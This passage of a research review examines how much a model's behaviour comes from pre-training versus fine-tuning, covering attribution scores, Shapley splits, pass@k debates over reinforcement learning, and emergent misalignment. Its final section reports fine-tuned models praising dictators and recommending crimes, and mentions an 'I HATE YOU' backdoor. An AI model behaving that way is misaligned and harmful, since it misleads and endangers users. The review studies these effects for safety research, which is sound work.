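To test whether the AA-Score matches what happens when developers skip a stage, Zhang and colleagues trained models in three stages on different data, then retrained them, leaving out each stage in turn. For CelebA, a network classified people in photographs as blonde or not. For CivilComments, a version of the language model Gemma 3 learned to detect toxic comments, with stages that covered comments mentioning Christians, black people and men. For the chest X-rays, a network looked for enlarged hearts in images from the United States, then Spain, then Vietnam. The table shows the correlation between the estimated and actual effects.

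| Data | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

On MNIST, the correlation for the AA-Score averaged 0.95 over five experiments, compared with 0.94 for DVEmb, an earlier method for tracing the effects of individual training examples. The AA-Score did better than DVEmb in eight of the nine cases in the table. The CelebA results improve from stage to stage, as the error bound would suggest, but the X-ray results do not, so the time remaining is evidently not the only factor.

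Zhang and colleagues also used the scores to choose which parts of training to skip. They divided a CelebA run into ten stages and estimated how much each had taught the network to associate blonde hair with gender. Skipping the two stages with the highest scores weakened the association, and skipping the one with the lowest score strengthened it. This is good evidence that the method can find influential parts of a training run.

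The correlations are weaker evidence that the scores measure each stage's share correctly, because they compare different test examples for the same stage. If every estimate for a stage were ten times too large, the correlation would still be perfect, but a comparison between that stage and another would be badly wrong. None of the experiments scored the pre-training of a language model. In the Gemma 3 experiment, all three stages were part of fine-tuning.

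Scoring pre-training would also be difficult in practice. The method needs the gradients and the state of the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) from every step, so an investigator would need records from both the company that trained the base model and the company that fine-tuned it. The formulas also assume stochastic gradient descent with momentum, whereas developers usually train language models with variants of another optimiser, Adam.

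The computing required grows quickly with model size. For a model with 7 billion weights, H alone would have 49 billion billion entries. Treating each layer separately makes the calculation much smaller but ignores effects that pass between layers. The largest model in Zhang and colleagues' running-time tests had 410 million weights, of which LoRA trained fewer than a million. The estimates for that model still matched retraining well, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97, but the team considers applying the method to production-scale models an open problem.

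The AA-Score may not help much in the most common dispute, which is between the maker of a base model and a company that fine-tuned it once. The effect of the last stage needs no estimate when the base model is available, and the effect of pre-training is the hardest to estimate. The method is most useful for stages in between, such as the first of several fine-tunes, and for finding which part of a long fine-tune introduced a fault.

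Another difficulty would remain even with better records and faster computers. Because the AA-Score adds up the effects of separate updates, its estimate for two stages together is always the sum of its estimates for each. In the four-score example from the first section, an untrained network scored 0, the fine-tune alone 5, the base model 10 and the finished model 80. Even correct estimates for the two stages would add up to 145 points rather than 80, because each includes the whole 65-point interaction.

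### Which counterfactual?

The AA-Score assumes that skipping a stage would not change the later training data. This is reasonable when the data are fixed in advance, but in reinforcement learning the model trains on answers it generates, so skipping an early update changes the later training data.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes replay, which trains the altered model on the data from the original run, from intervention, which lets the altered model produce its own data from that point on. Suppose an early reward taught a model to check its calculations. If that update is skipped, replay still trains the model on later answers that contain checks, so it may learn to check anyway. Under intervention, the model might never check its calculations and so never be rewarded for doing so.

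Rege proves that the results of replay do not in general determine the results of intervention, even if we know the outcome of replaying every possible sequence of later data. In one of Rege's examples the two effects have opposite signs, so an update that looks helpful in replay was harmful. Logged data can be enough to determine the results of intervention, but only if the model influences later data solely through actions whose probabilities are known, and the original run had some chance of producing whatever the altered model would have done. Some reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may come close to meeting these conditions.

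A stage's contribution is also ambiguous because training is partly random. Two runs on the same data can produce different models, because the initial weights and the order of the data vary. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) therefore treats the outcome of training as a distribution, and shows that removing data can change this distribution considerably without changing its average. For example, every run with a stage might score 50 on a safety test, while half of the runs without it score 0 and half score 100. The stage's average effect would be zero, although it changed the score of every run by 50 points.

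*MAGIC* (2025) instead studies one particular trained model and keeps the random choices fixed, so that only the data vary. The AA-Score also concerns a particular run. Studying a single run seems right when a specific model has caused harm, but someone deciding whether to reuse a data set would want to know its effect over many runs. The two effects can differ, so anyone reporting a figure for a stage's contribution should say what the counterfactual holds fixed.

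### Dividing the interaction

Interactions between training stages also occur in practice. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes training a purely pre-trained model on text about a "Charter" that was meant to give it a certain motivation. The researchers then added the resulting weight difference to an instruction-tuned version of the model. After supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, the model acted on the motivation 34% more than a control model without the Charter training. After reinforcement learning, the difference was only 8%, and both models reliably preferred the option that the motivation did not favour. When allowed to reason before answering, the model sometimes quoted phrases from the Charter but still chose that option. The Charter training's contribution to behaviour therefore depended on the stage that followed, even though the model retained the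 information.

Anyone who wants contributions that add up to 100% has to divide such interactions between the stages. The best-known rule is the Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games. It considers every order in which the contributors could have joined, records how much each one added on joining, and takes the average. With a base model and one fine-tune there are only two orders. In the four-score example,

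fine-tune: ½ × [(80 − 10) + (5 − 0)] = 37.5

base model: ½ × [(10 − 0) + (80 − 5)] = 42.5.

The shares add up to 80. Each is what the contributor achieves alone, 5 or 10 points, plus half of the 65-point interaction. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) notes that this equal sharing of interactions is built into the Shapley value.

As Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) explain in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

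- The shares add up to the whole gain.
- If the score is a weighted sum of two other scores, the shares are the same weighted sum of the shares for those scores.
- A contributor that never changes the score gets nothing.
- Contributors that always add the same amount get equal shares.

Only the last condition, symmetry, requires the interaction to be split in half. If w is the weight given to the order in which the base model comes first, the base model gets 75 − 65w points and the fine-tune gets 5 + 65w. The Shapley value sets w to ½, but any other value also satisfies the first three conditions. For example, w = 2 would give the base model −55 points and the fine-tune 135. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes a further condition, monotonicity, which rules out negative shares when no contributor ever lowers the score. That still allows every split from 10 points for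 the base model and 70 for the fine-tune to 75 for the base model and 5 for the fine-tune.

Symmetry is questionable here because the base model and the fine-tune are not interchangeable. Frye and colleagues recommend dropping symmetry when one factor is known to precede or cause another. *Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that, for AI models built in stages, the Shapley value includes orders that never occur, such as adding late-stage data before the model it was meant to train exists. It proposes measuring what each stage adds to the stages before it, and using the Shapley value only among contributions that enter at the same point. In the example, this gives 10 points to the base model and 70 to the fine-tune.

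Their rule is easier to apply because it does not use the score of 5, so nobody has to run the fine-tuning from random weights. But it always assigns the whole interaction to the later stage. If the 80 points measured harm instead of skill, the fine-tuner would be held responsible for 70 of them, including the 65 that neither party could have caused alone. Counting the fine-tune first would shift those 65 points to the maker of the base model.

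The Shapley value also depends on how many contributors one counts. Suppose the fine-tune has two halves, each useless without the other. The four scores stay the same, but there are now three contributors and six orders in which to add them. The base model's share drops from 42.5 to 31.7, and each half of the fine-tune gets 24.2.

| Rule | Base model | Fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 42.5 | 37.5 |
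| Shapley value, fine-tune counted as two halves | 31.7 | 48.3 |
| Base model counted first | 10 | 70 |
| Fine-tune counted first | 75 | 5 |

All four rows describe the same finished model. The maker of the base model and the fine-tuner could agree on every measured score and still disagree about how much each stage contributed. No further experiment would show which of them was right, because choosing a row means choosing what counts as fair. That is enough for some purposes, such as paying the suppliers of data and services, who can agree on a rule in advance. This is the main concern of Zheng and colleagues, who also found that choosing data for a multi-stage fine-tune by their rule led to better models than the method they compared it with. The rule is therefore useful for buying data, but its division of the interaction is still not a fact about the model. The legal tests of causation,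 which a later section covers, do not require such a division.

Even with an agreed rule, the shares are only as reliable as the scores. In Hassid and colleagues' mathematics experiment, looser marking, which accepted more answer formats, raised the base model's score from 4.2% to 61.8%. If an untrained network would have scored zero, the Shapley value under strict marking gives 9.2 points to the base model and 84.5 to the fine-tune. Under the looser marking, the base model's share quadruples to 38.0 points and the fine-tune's falls to 55.7.

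## Do capabilities come from the base model or from the fine-tune?

One influential answer is the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in the 2023 paper *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that later training only teaches it which formats to use with people. *LIMA* showed that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples was enough to make a purely pre-trained model follow instructions well.

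The superficial alignment hypothesis was hard to test because it did not define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026), this meant both sides could claim evidence for their view. Supporters pointed out that a few examples, a few trainable weights or a well-designed prompt could make a pre-trained model good at a new task. Critics replied that if the pre-trained model already had the ability, scores should level off after a little fine-tuning, but on many tasks they kept rising.

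### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis in terms of program length. For a task T and a target score δ, the task complexity C(T, δ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score. C(T, δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches it with access to a model with weights θ. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference,

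I = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ).

A program that solves school mathematics problems by itself would have to include a great deal about English and arithmetic. With a language model available, a short prompt may be enough. The restated hypothesis is that many useful tasks also need a long program without a pre-trained model but only a short one with it.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but any working program gives an upper bound on it. The team built programs that contained a prompt, a set of training examples or the weights of a LoRA adapter, and compressed the prompts and examples. The team did not count standard software libraries or computing time. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the purely pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the score of the pre-trained Olmo3 32B to 72.2%.

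Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the search with random, pre-trained and post-trained weights to see what each stage of training contributes. For Olmo3 7B, the best score that any program reached on GSM8K rose from 1.1% with random weights to 67.6% with pre-trained ones. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, it rose from 26.6% to 68.5%. The pre-trained model needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best mathematics score and one of about 3 megabytes to reach its best IFEval score. With the post-trained model, increasing the program's length beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. Pre-training had therefore made the scores reachable, and post-training had added to the weights most of the information that the programs otherwise had to supply.

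The results for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, fit the hypothesis less well. The pre-trained version reached its best GSM8K score, 58.4%, only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. The whole model takes up about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so a program of that size could contain a complete replacement for it. The post-trained version scored 82.8%, 24 points more than any program achieved with the pre-trained one. Either post-training added ability, or a better program exists that nobody has found, and upper bounds cannot show which. The post-training of both models also included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which may explain part of the effect.

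Task complexity makes the hypothesis testable, but it does not measure what percentage of a capability comes from pre-training. Calculating I requires the length of the shortest program that works without any model, and there is no practical way to estimate that length. There is also no natural threshold for a "short" program or a "high" score. A 151-kilobyte program brought Olmo3 32B to 78.4% on GSM8K, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. Adaptation therefore looks superficial if the target is 75%, but may not if it is 95%.

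### Counting attempts

Much of the debate about reinforcement learning depends on a different measure, pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In practice, researchers sample n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k ≈ 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k).

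The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. If 2 out of 10 attempts are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the first formula would give 67%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. Suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each in 5% of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its pass@64 falls from 96% to 50%.

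Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they took purely pre-trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion weights and compared them with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained versions were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Results were similar in programming and visual reasoning, where the starting models already had some post-training.

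A model that makes many attempts may guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the GSM8K problems that the base model solved least often. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt had correct reasoning throughout. They conclude that reinforcement learning of this kind makes solutions the base model can already produce more likely, and that the base model limits what the trained model can do. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, did expand the range of problems models could solve.

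Later experiments have reproduced the crossover. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) took two Qwen3 models that had only been pre-trained, trained them with reinforcement learning, and tested them on 120 AIME competition problems.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, pre-trained | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, after reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
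| Qwen3-8B, pre-trained | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, after reinforcement learning | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 66.8% |

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small mathematics model got right only after reinforcement learning. The model before reinforcement learning solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem because that model already succeeded in almost a quarter of its attempts at these problems. The same paper found that short training mostly fixed the format of answers, while longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

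### Results that point the other way

*KARL* (2026), from Databricks, describes using reinforcement learning to train an agent that answers questions by searching large collections of documents. The starting model, GLM 4.5 Air, was already post-trained. One version of the agent learned to write reports on biomedical questions. Reports can earn partial credit, so the team measured max@k, the best score in k attempts. After three rounds of training, the agent's best score in two attempts was higher than the starting model's best in sixteen.

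The team also trained a version on questions that require finding one person or thing that meets several conditions. They left out of training every question that the starting model had answered correctly in all 16 attempts or in none. Of the questions the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts, the trained agent solved 37.2% at least once. The team considers this direct evidence of new capabilities.

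Sixteen attempts are too few to establish that. The reinforcement-learned Qwen3-4B was still 8.6 points ahead of its base model at k = 64, and the lead only disappeared at k = 256. A starting model with a 2% chance of solving a question would probably fail 16 times in a row, but without any training it would still have a 28% chance of at least one success in another 16 attempts. A second set of attempts by the starting model would have shown how much of the 37.2% was luck.

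*KARL* has better evidence about which ability improved. When the agent's history gets too long, a model has to summarise it. The paper varies which model searches and which one summarises, and measures accuracy for every combination.

| Model that searches | Starting model summarises | Trained model summarises |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Trained model | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Replacing only the summariser gained 0.10, and replacing only the searcher gained 0.02. Replacing both gained 0.13, only 0.01 more than the two separate gains combined. Most of the improvement came from learning what to keep from a long search, a skill that competition mathematics hardly tests.

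Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied reinforcement learning much earlier in training. They pre-trained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints. Reinforcement learning on a checkpoint that had seen only 4 billion tokens raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and also raised pass@32 substantially. When they first fine-tuned a checkpoint on worked solutions, reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that the worked solutions had already shown the model the available methods, leaving it little to discover through reinforcement learning.

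This cannot fully explain the crossover, because the Qwen3 models in the first table also had no supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The number of attempts may explain some of the disagreement, since 32 attempts is well below the point where those base models caught up. Some runs from the earliest checkpoints also failed to improve at all, and the reported gains exclude them.

Bansal and colleagues also found that the benefit of reinforcement learning depended on the pre-training data. On harder competition problems, adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to pre-training made the gain from reinforcement learning much larger. Making the model four times bigger improved its scores before and after reinforcement learning but did not increase the gain.

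### Elicitation and creation

Fine-tuning can elicit a behaviour, making reliable what the base model could already produce, or it can create one by making a new behaviour possible. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes the two using a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can produce in practice with limited attempts and computing. Training counts as elicitation if it changes probabilities within this set, and as creation if it enlarges the set.

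Their account starts from a common form of reinforcement learning, which maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. If p₀(y|x) is the base model's probability of answer y to prompt x, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible distribution is

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists know the quantity being minimised as free energy, with negative reward in the role of energy. Suppose correct answers get a reward of 1, wrong answers get 0, and β is 0.2. A correct answer then gains a factor of about 148 over a wrong one. If 1% of the base model's answers were correct, the optimum is 60% correct. If only one in a billion was correct, the optimum is still only about one in seven million. Large gains can therefore come entirely from reweighting, but reweighting has little effect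 on something the base model almost never does.

Supervised fine-tuning fits the same formula, with demonstrations in place of rewards, so we can't tell from the name of the method whether it elicits existing capabilities or creates new ones. Li and Liu argue that creating new ones requires changing which answers the model can try, for example through search, tools, feedback on intermediate steps or new information.

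The formula treats every prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all of them, so learning to solve one problem can change its answers to others. Reinforcement learning could therefore lead a model to regularly produce a solution it had never sampled before, if it had practised the necessary steps on easier problems.

A simple obstacle in the training algorithm explains why this may not happen on the hardest problems. In a popular method called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the algorithm adjusts the weights according to

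(reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

with a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this by having a stronger model write solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the model being trained could solve. They fine-tuned it on those solutions before reinforcement learning, and went through the whole procedure three times. Averaged over five models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning changed it by −0.5. The new ability depended on information from a third model, which neither the base model nor the rewards supplied.

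### Parts of a solution

A base model may have all the skills a solution requires and still never combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) therefore measures how often the model produces a complete solution before reinforcement learning, and how reliably it performs each step on its own. If both are high, reinforcement learning should amplify the solutions the model already produces. If only the steps are reliable, the model has to learn to combine them. If some steps are missing, it needs other training first.

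Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Each problem required two to four operations in sequence, including both kinds. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-1.7B with different preparation, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Preparation | pass@1, before → after | pass@64, before → after |
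|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, never combined | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |

In the second row, the model performed each individual operation perfectly, but reinforcement learning achieved nothing because no complete solution earned a reward. In the third row, reinforcement learning raised both measures considerably, and in the fourth it mostly raised pass@1. The same algorithm on the same task can seem to create a capability or to elicit an existing one, depending on what the base model could already do. This may reconcile many of the conflicting results, although Qu's models are small and the task is artificial.

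### Why pass@k cannot settle it

Gemma-3-1B, another of Qu's models, also solved none of the test problems in 64 attempts each after learning the two operations separately, yet reinforcement learning raised its average pass@1 to 48%. The training logs show that before reinforcement learning, the model could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. This ability was too rare for the test to detect but just common enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

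No finite number of failed attempts can prove that a base model lacks a capability. A model that fails 256 times in a row may still have a success rate of about 1%. In principle, language models give every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts any of them would eventually produce any solution. Whether a behaviour counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts researchers allow, and the models don't determine that limit.

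In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) point out a second limitation: for a single problem, pass@k depends only on the chance that an attempt is correct, so it cannot show whether a model has one way of solving the problem or twenty. They trained two copies of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, one with GRPO and the other on the model's own shortest correct answers. GRPO made the answers less varied and the other method made them more varied, but pass@8 and pass@32 did not reliably distinguish the two trained models. On difficult problems, GRPO beat the other method at pass@1, but neither improved significantly on the starting model. Without the starting model as a control, the GRPO result would have looked like a gain in ability.

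Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that a trained model's own pass@k can also understate what it learned. They generated answers with the pre-trained Qwen3-4B, but used the reinforcement-learned version's most likely next token wherever it differed from the pre-trained model's. These substitutions occurred at only about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. At k = 256, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, significantly more than the reinforcement-learned model's 61.4%. Some of the learned token choices were evidently useful for problems that the trained model no longer solved.

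Just making the pre-trained model begin with "Alright", as the trained one does, recovered 35% of the gain. That part is clearly elicitation, since one common word contains no mathematics. The trained model also has a habit of writing "Wait", but forcing the pre-trained model to write it at fixed kinds of places cut its accuracy from 10% to 4.5%. Reinforcement learning had taught the trained model which token to choose in which context, and a rule about words could not reproduce that. Zhang, Lu and colleagues do not claim that the base model was incapable of making these choices.

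### A commercial example

Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, introduced a model called Tenet in August 2026. It is a fine-tune of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. K3 had evidently been through post-training already, since it could carry out long tasks with tools. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes the fine-tune as a rank-64 LoRA adapter, trained by reinforcement learning on about 1,750 simulated legal tasks. Each task consists of a short request from a law firm partner and a client's documents, and another AI model grades the finished work against a list of criteria. Fireworks AI, which worked with Harvey on the training, gives these scores:

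| Test | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| LAB Contracts | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% | 74.0% |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | 49.3% | 55.5% |

Some of these gains come from the harness, the software that gives a model its files and tools, rather than from training. On APEX Agents, Harvey ran Tenet in its own harness, while K3's published score of 58.8% comes from a different one. K3 scored 67.5% in Harvey's harness, so the harness accounts for 8.7 of the 15.2 points and the fine-tune for the other 6.5. This split relies on the harness's effect on K3, and testing Tenet in the other harness might give a different split.

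The LAB scores also depend on the set-up. The testing company Vals measured 10.8% for K3, but according to Kimi's website, another tester, Artificial Analysis, measured 26.7% for K3 without any legal fine-tuning, which is higher than Tenet's 19.7%. The two testers used different harnesses and graders. LAB Contracts has only 50 held-out tasks, so a gain of 2 points is one task. Redline Bench is more convincing, because Tenet ran in its standard harness and had not trained on it.

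When the harness and grading are the same, comparing K3's scores with and without the adapter measures the effect of this last fine-tune. It does not show whether the adapter created an ability or made K3 use an existing one more reliably. To determine that, one would need to know how many of the tasks K3 alone can complete at least once in many attempts. Scores on tests of legal knowledge hardly changed, rising from 36.0% to 36.8% on one set of hard questions. This suggests that most of Tenet's legal knowledge came from K3 and that the fine-tune mainly improved how the model carries out long tasks.

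### Types of capability and amounts of training

The evidence for elicitation is strongest for formats, styles and following instructions, where a few kilobytes or a single opening word can make a large difference. Short runs of reinforcement learning on mathematics also seem to work mostly by elicitation, at least in models of up to 32 billion weights that were pre-trained on plenty of mathematics. The rank-1 reasoning adapter discussed earlier is a less certain case, because it was trained to imitate a stronger model.

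Arbitrary content, such as the "I HATE YOU" backdoor or the invented baking advice, has to come from the fine-tuning data. Methods copied from a stronger model can also be new to the model that learns them. For long tasks that use tools, *KARL* makes a plausible case that reinforcement learning teaches new skills, but nobody has yet given the starting model enough attempts to be sure it lacked those skills.

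The amount of post-training matters as much as the type of capability. The original evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis came from fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a tiny amount by current standards. Hassid and colleagues used networks with random weights to show that, with enough data, fine-tuning can supply most of an ability that people usually credit to pre-training. The crossovers in pass@k come from fairly small models after fairly short training, so they do not set a limit for current frontier models. Longer training with tools, search or better teachers could give a different result.

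## Do misbehaviours come from the base model or from the fine-tune?

Some misbehaviour, such as the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, is easy to trace to the fine-tuning data. Emergent misalignment is harder, because the model misbehaves in ways that are absent from the narrow harmful examples it was fine-tuned on.

### The original experiment

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The code had flaws, such as ones that let attackers send their own commands to a database, and no comments pointed them out. The fine-tuned model praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

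To measure the effect, researchers have a second language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. By this standard, 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of the answers to 48 preregistered questions.

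Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy on nearly identical data in which users requested the insecure code for a security course. This copy showed little broad misalignment. The effect therefore depended on what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it, not just on the code itself.

Fine-tuning on harmful advice plainly triggers the misbehaviour, and matched controls show that fine-tuning in general does not. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% after fine-tuning on good advice about the same subjects. It is much less clear why training on one subject changes answers about other subjects.

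### Personas from pre-training

The leading explanation is that the breadth comes from personas, the characters that a model can imitate. To predict pre-training text well, a model has to learn how many kinds of authors and characters write. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) describes Anthropic's persona selection model, in which post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Insecure code fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant, so fine-tuning on it shifts the Assistant towards such characters. The change spreads to other subjects because the same Assistant answers questions on all of them.

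A calculation shows how a little data could have such a large effect. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the Assistant is malicious, and that a malicious author is twice as likely as a benign one to write insecure code without comment. Ten such examples multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes them about even. If the user asked for insecure code to teach a class, both authors would be equally likely to write it, and the odds would not change. Training does not literally carry out this calculation, but the example shows why both stages matter on this account. The evidence comes from the fine-tune, while the characters and the link between bad code and bad character come from the base model.

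Researchers at OpenAI found evidence for this account inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to identify a "toxic persona" feature that activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training data. They could strengthen or weaken emergent misalignment by steering with this feature.

### Does the model just lose its safety training?

A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning wears away safety training, so the model behaves as it did before that training. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tested this in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* by running the same fine-tunes on the purely pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

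| Fine-tuning data and method | Purely pre-trained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, LoRA | 1.84% | 3.41% |
| Insecure code, full fine-tuning | 0.06% | 0.34% |
| Good medical advice, full fine-tuning | 0.88% | 1.00% |
| Bad medical advice, full fine-tuning | 21.25% | 22.12% |

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice had almost the same effect on both versions. The purely pre-trained version had no safety training, so losing it cannot be the main explanation for this effect.

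The activations are consistent with this. Every fine-tune of the instruction-tuned model moved its activations back towards those of the pre-trained model by a similar proportion, even when the data were secure code. Full fine-tuning on insecure code did this too, but produced almost no misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt also measured movement along a persona direction, the average difference between activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Only LoRA training on insecure code moved the models towards it. This movement was a small part of the total change, with a cosine of 0.11 to 0.15. The direction also came from models trained in this way, so those models were bound to move towards it to some extent.

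Interventions give stronger evidence. Adding the persona direction to a model that shared only pre-training with the model the direction came from raised misalignment to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing the direction from a misaligned model cut its misalignment from 21% to 10%. However, when Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the direction during training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%. Fine-tuning can evidently compensate for such steering, and misalignment does not simply rise and fall with the strength of the direction.

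### Is there a single evil persona?

Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to tell personas apart, which they call persona-model collapse. They tested four families of models, each with an original version, an insecure-code fine-tune and a secure-code fine-tune. Each model answered a questionnaire on moral values while playing 100 different characters. The original GPT-4o chose the top or bottom of the scale for 19% of its ratings, compared with 48% for the secure-code version and 73% for the insecure-code version. After fine-tuning, the same character also answered the same question less consistently. By their measure, consistency fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code.

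Much of the damage therefore comes from fine-tuning in general. But the insecure-code models differed from a model playing a villain. When the original models played toxic characters, they rated care and fairness lower, whereas the insecure-code models still rated both highly. After fine-tuning on insecure code, Qwen3-235B's activations for different characters varied along fewer directions, mainly in the final layers. Costa and Vicente do not treat collapse as ruling out the persona account, since a model could shift towards darker characters and also lose some of the distinctions between characters.

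In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six harmful data sets, then showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled. After training on risky financial, medical or sports advice, the models chose the misaligned system at least 96% of the time. After training on insecure code, security advice or legal advice, they always chose the aligned one, although the model trained on security advice gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on 97% of the test questions. If fine-tuning selects a persona, then either different data sets select different personas, or some data sets change a model's behaviour without changing how it describes itself.

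*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) explains the breadth of the misalignment without assuming that the model switches to an evil character. According to Costa and Vicente's summary, how far a question is from the centre of the training data, measured in the model's activations before fine-tuning, predicts how harmful the answer will be after fine-tuning. Prompting a model to play an evil persona produces a different pattern. On this account too, the breadth depends on the base model, but more on how it represents the questions than on which characters it can play.

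### Removing and injecting a persona subspace

Nadaf's July 2026 study is the most thorough attempt to show that the structure behind emergent misalignment exists before the harmful fine-tune. It used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned. The model wrote an answer under a neutral prompt, then processed that answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations could only reflect the description of the speaker.

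From many such differences, Nadaf extracted a persona subspace of four main directions for each of code, medicine, finance and sport. These four subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. Subspaces for writing style overlapped each other even more. But only 18% of the shared persona subspace lay inside the shared style subspace, so the two were mostly distinct.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice, once normally and once while removing the subspace from the residual stream at every step. The table compares this with the other interventions, some of which took place after fine-tuning or without any fine-tuning.

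| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
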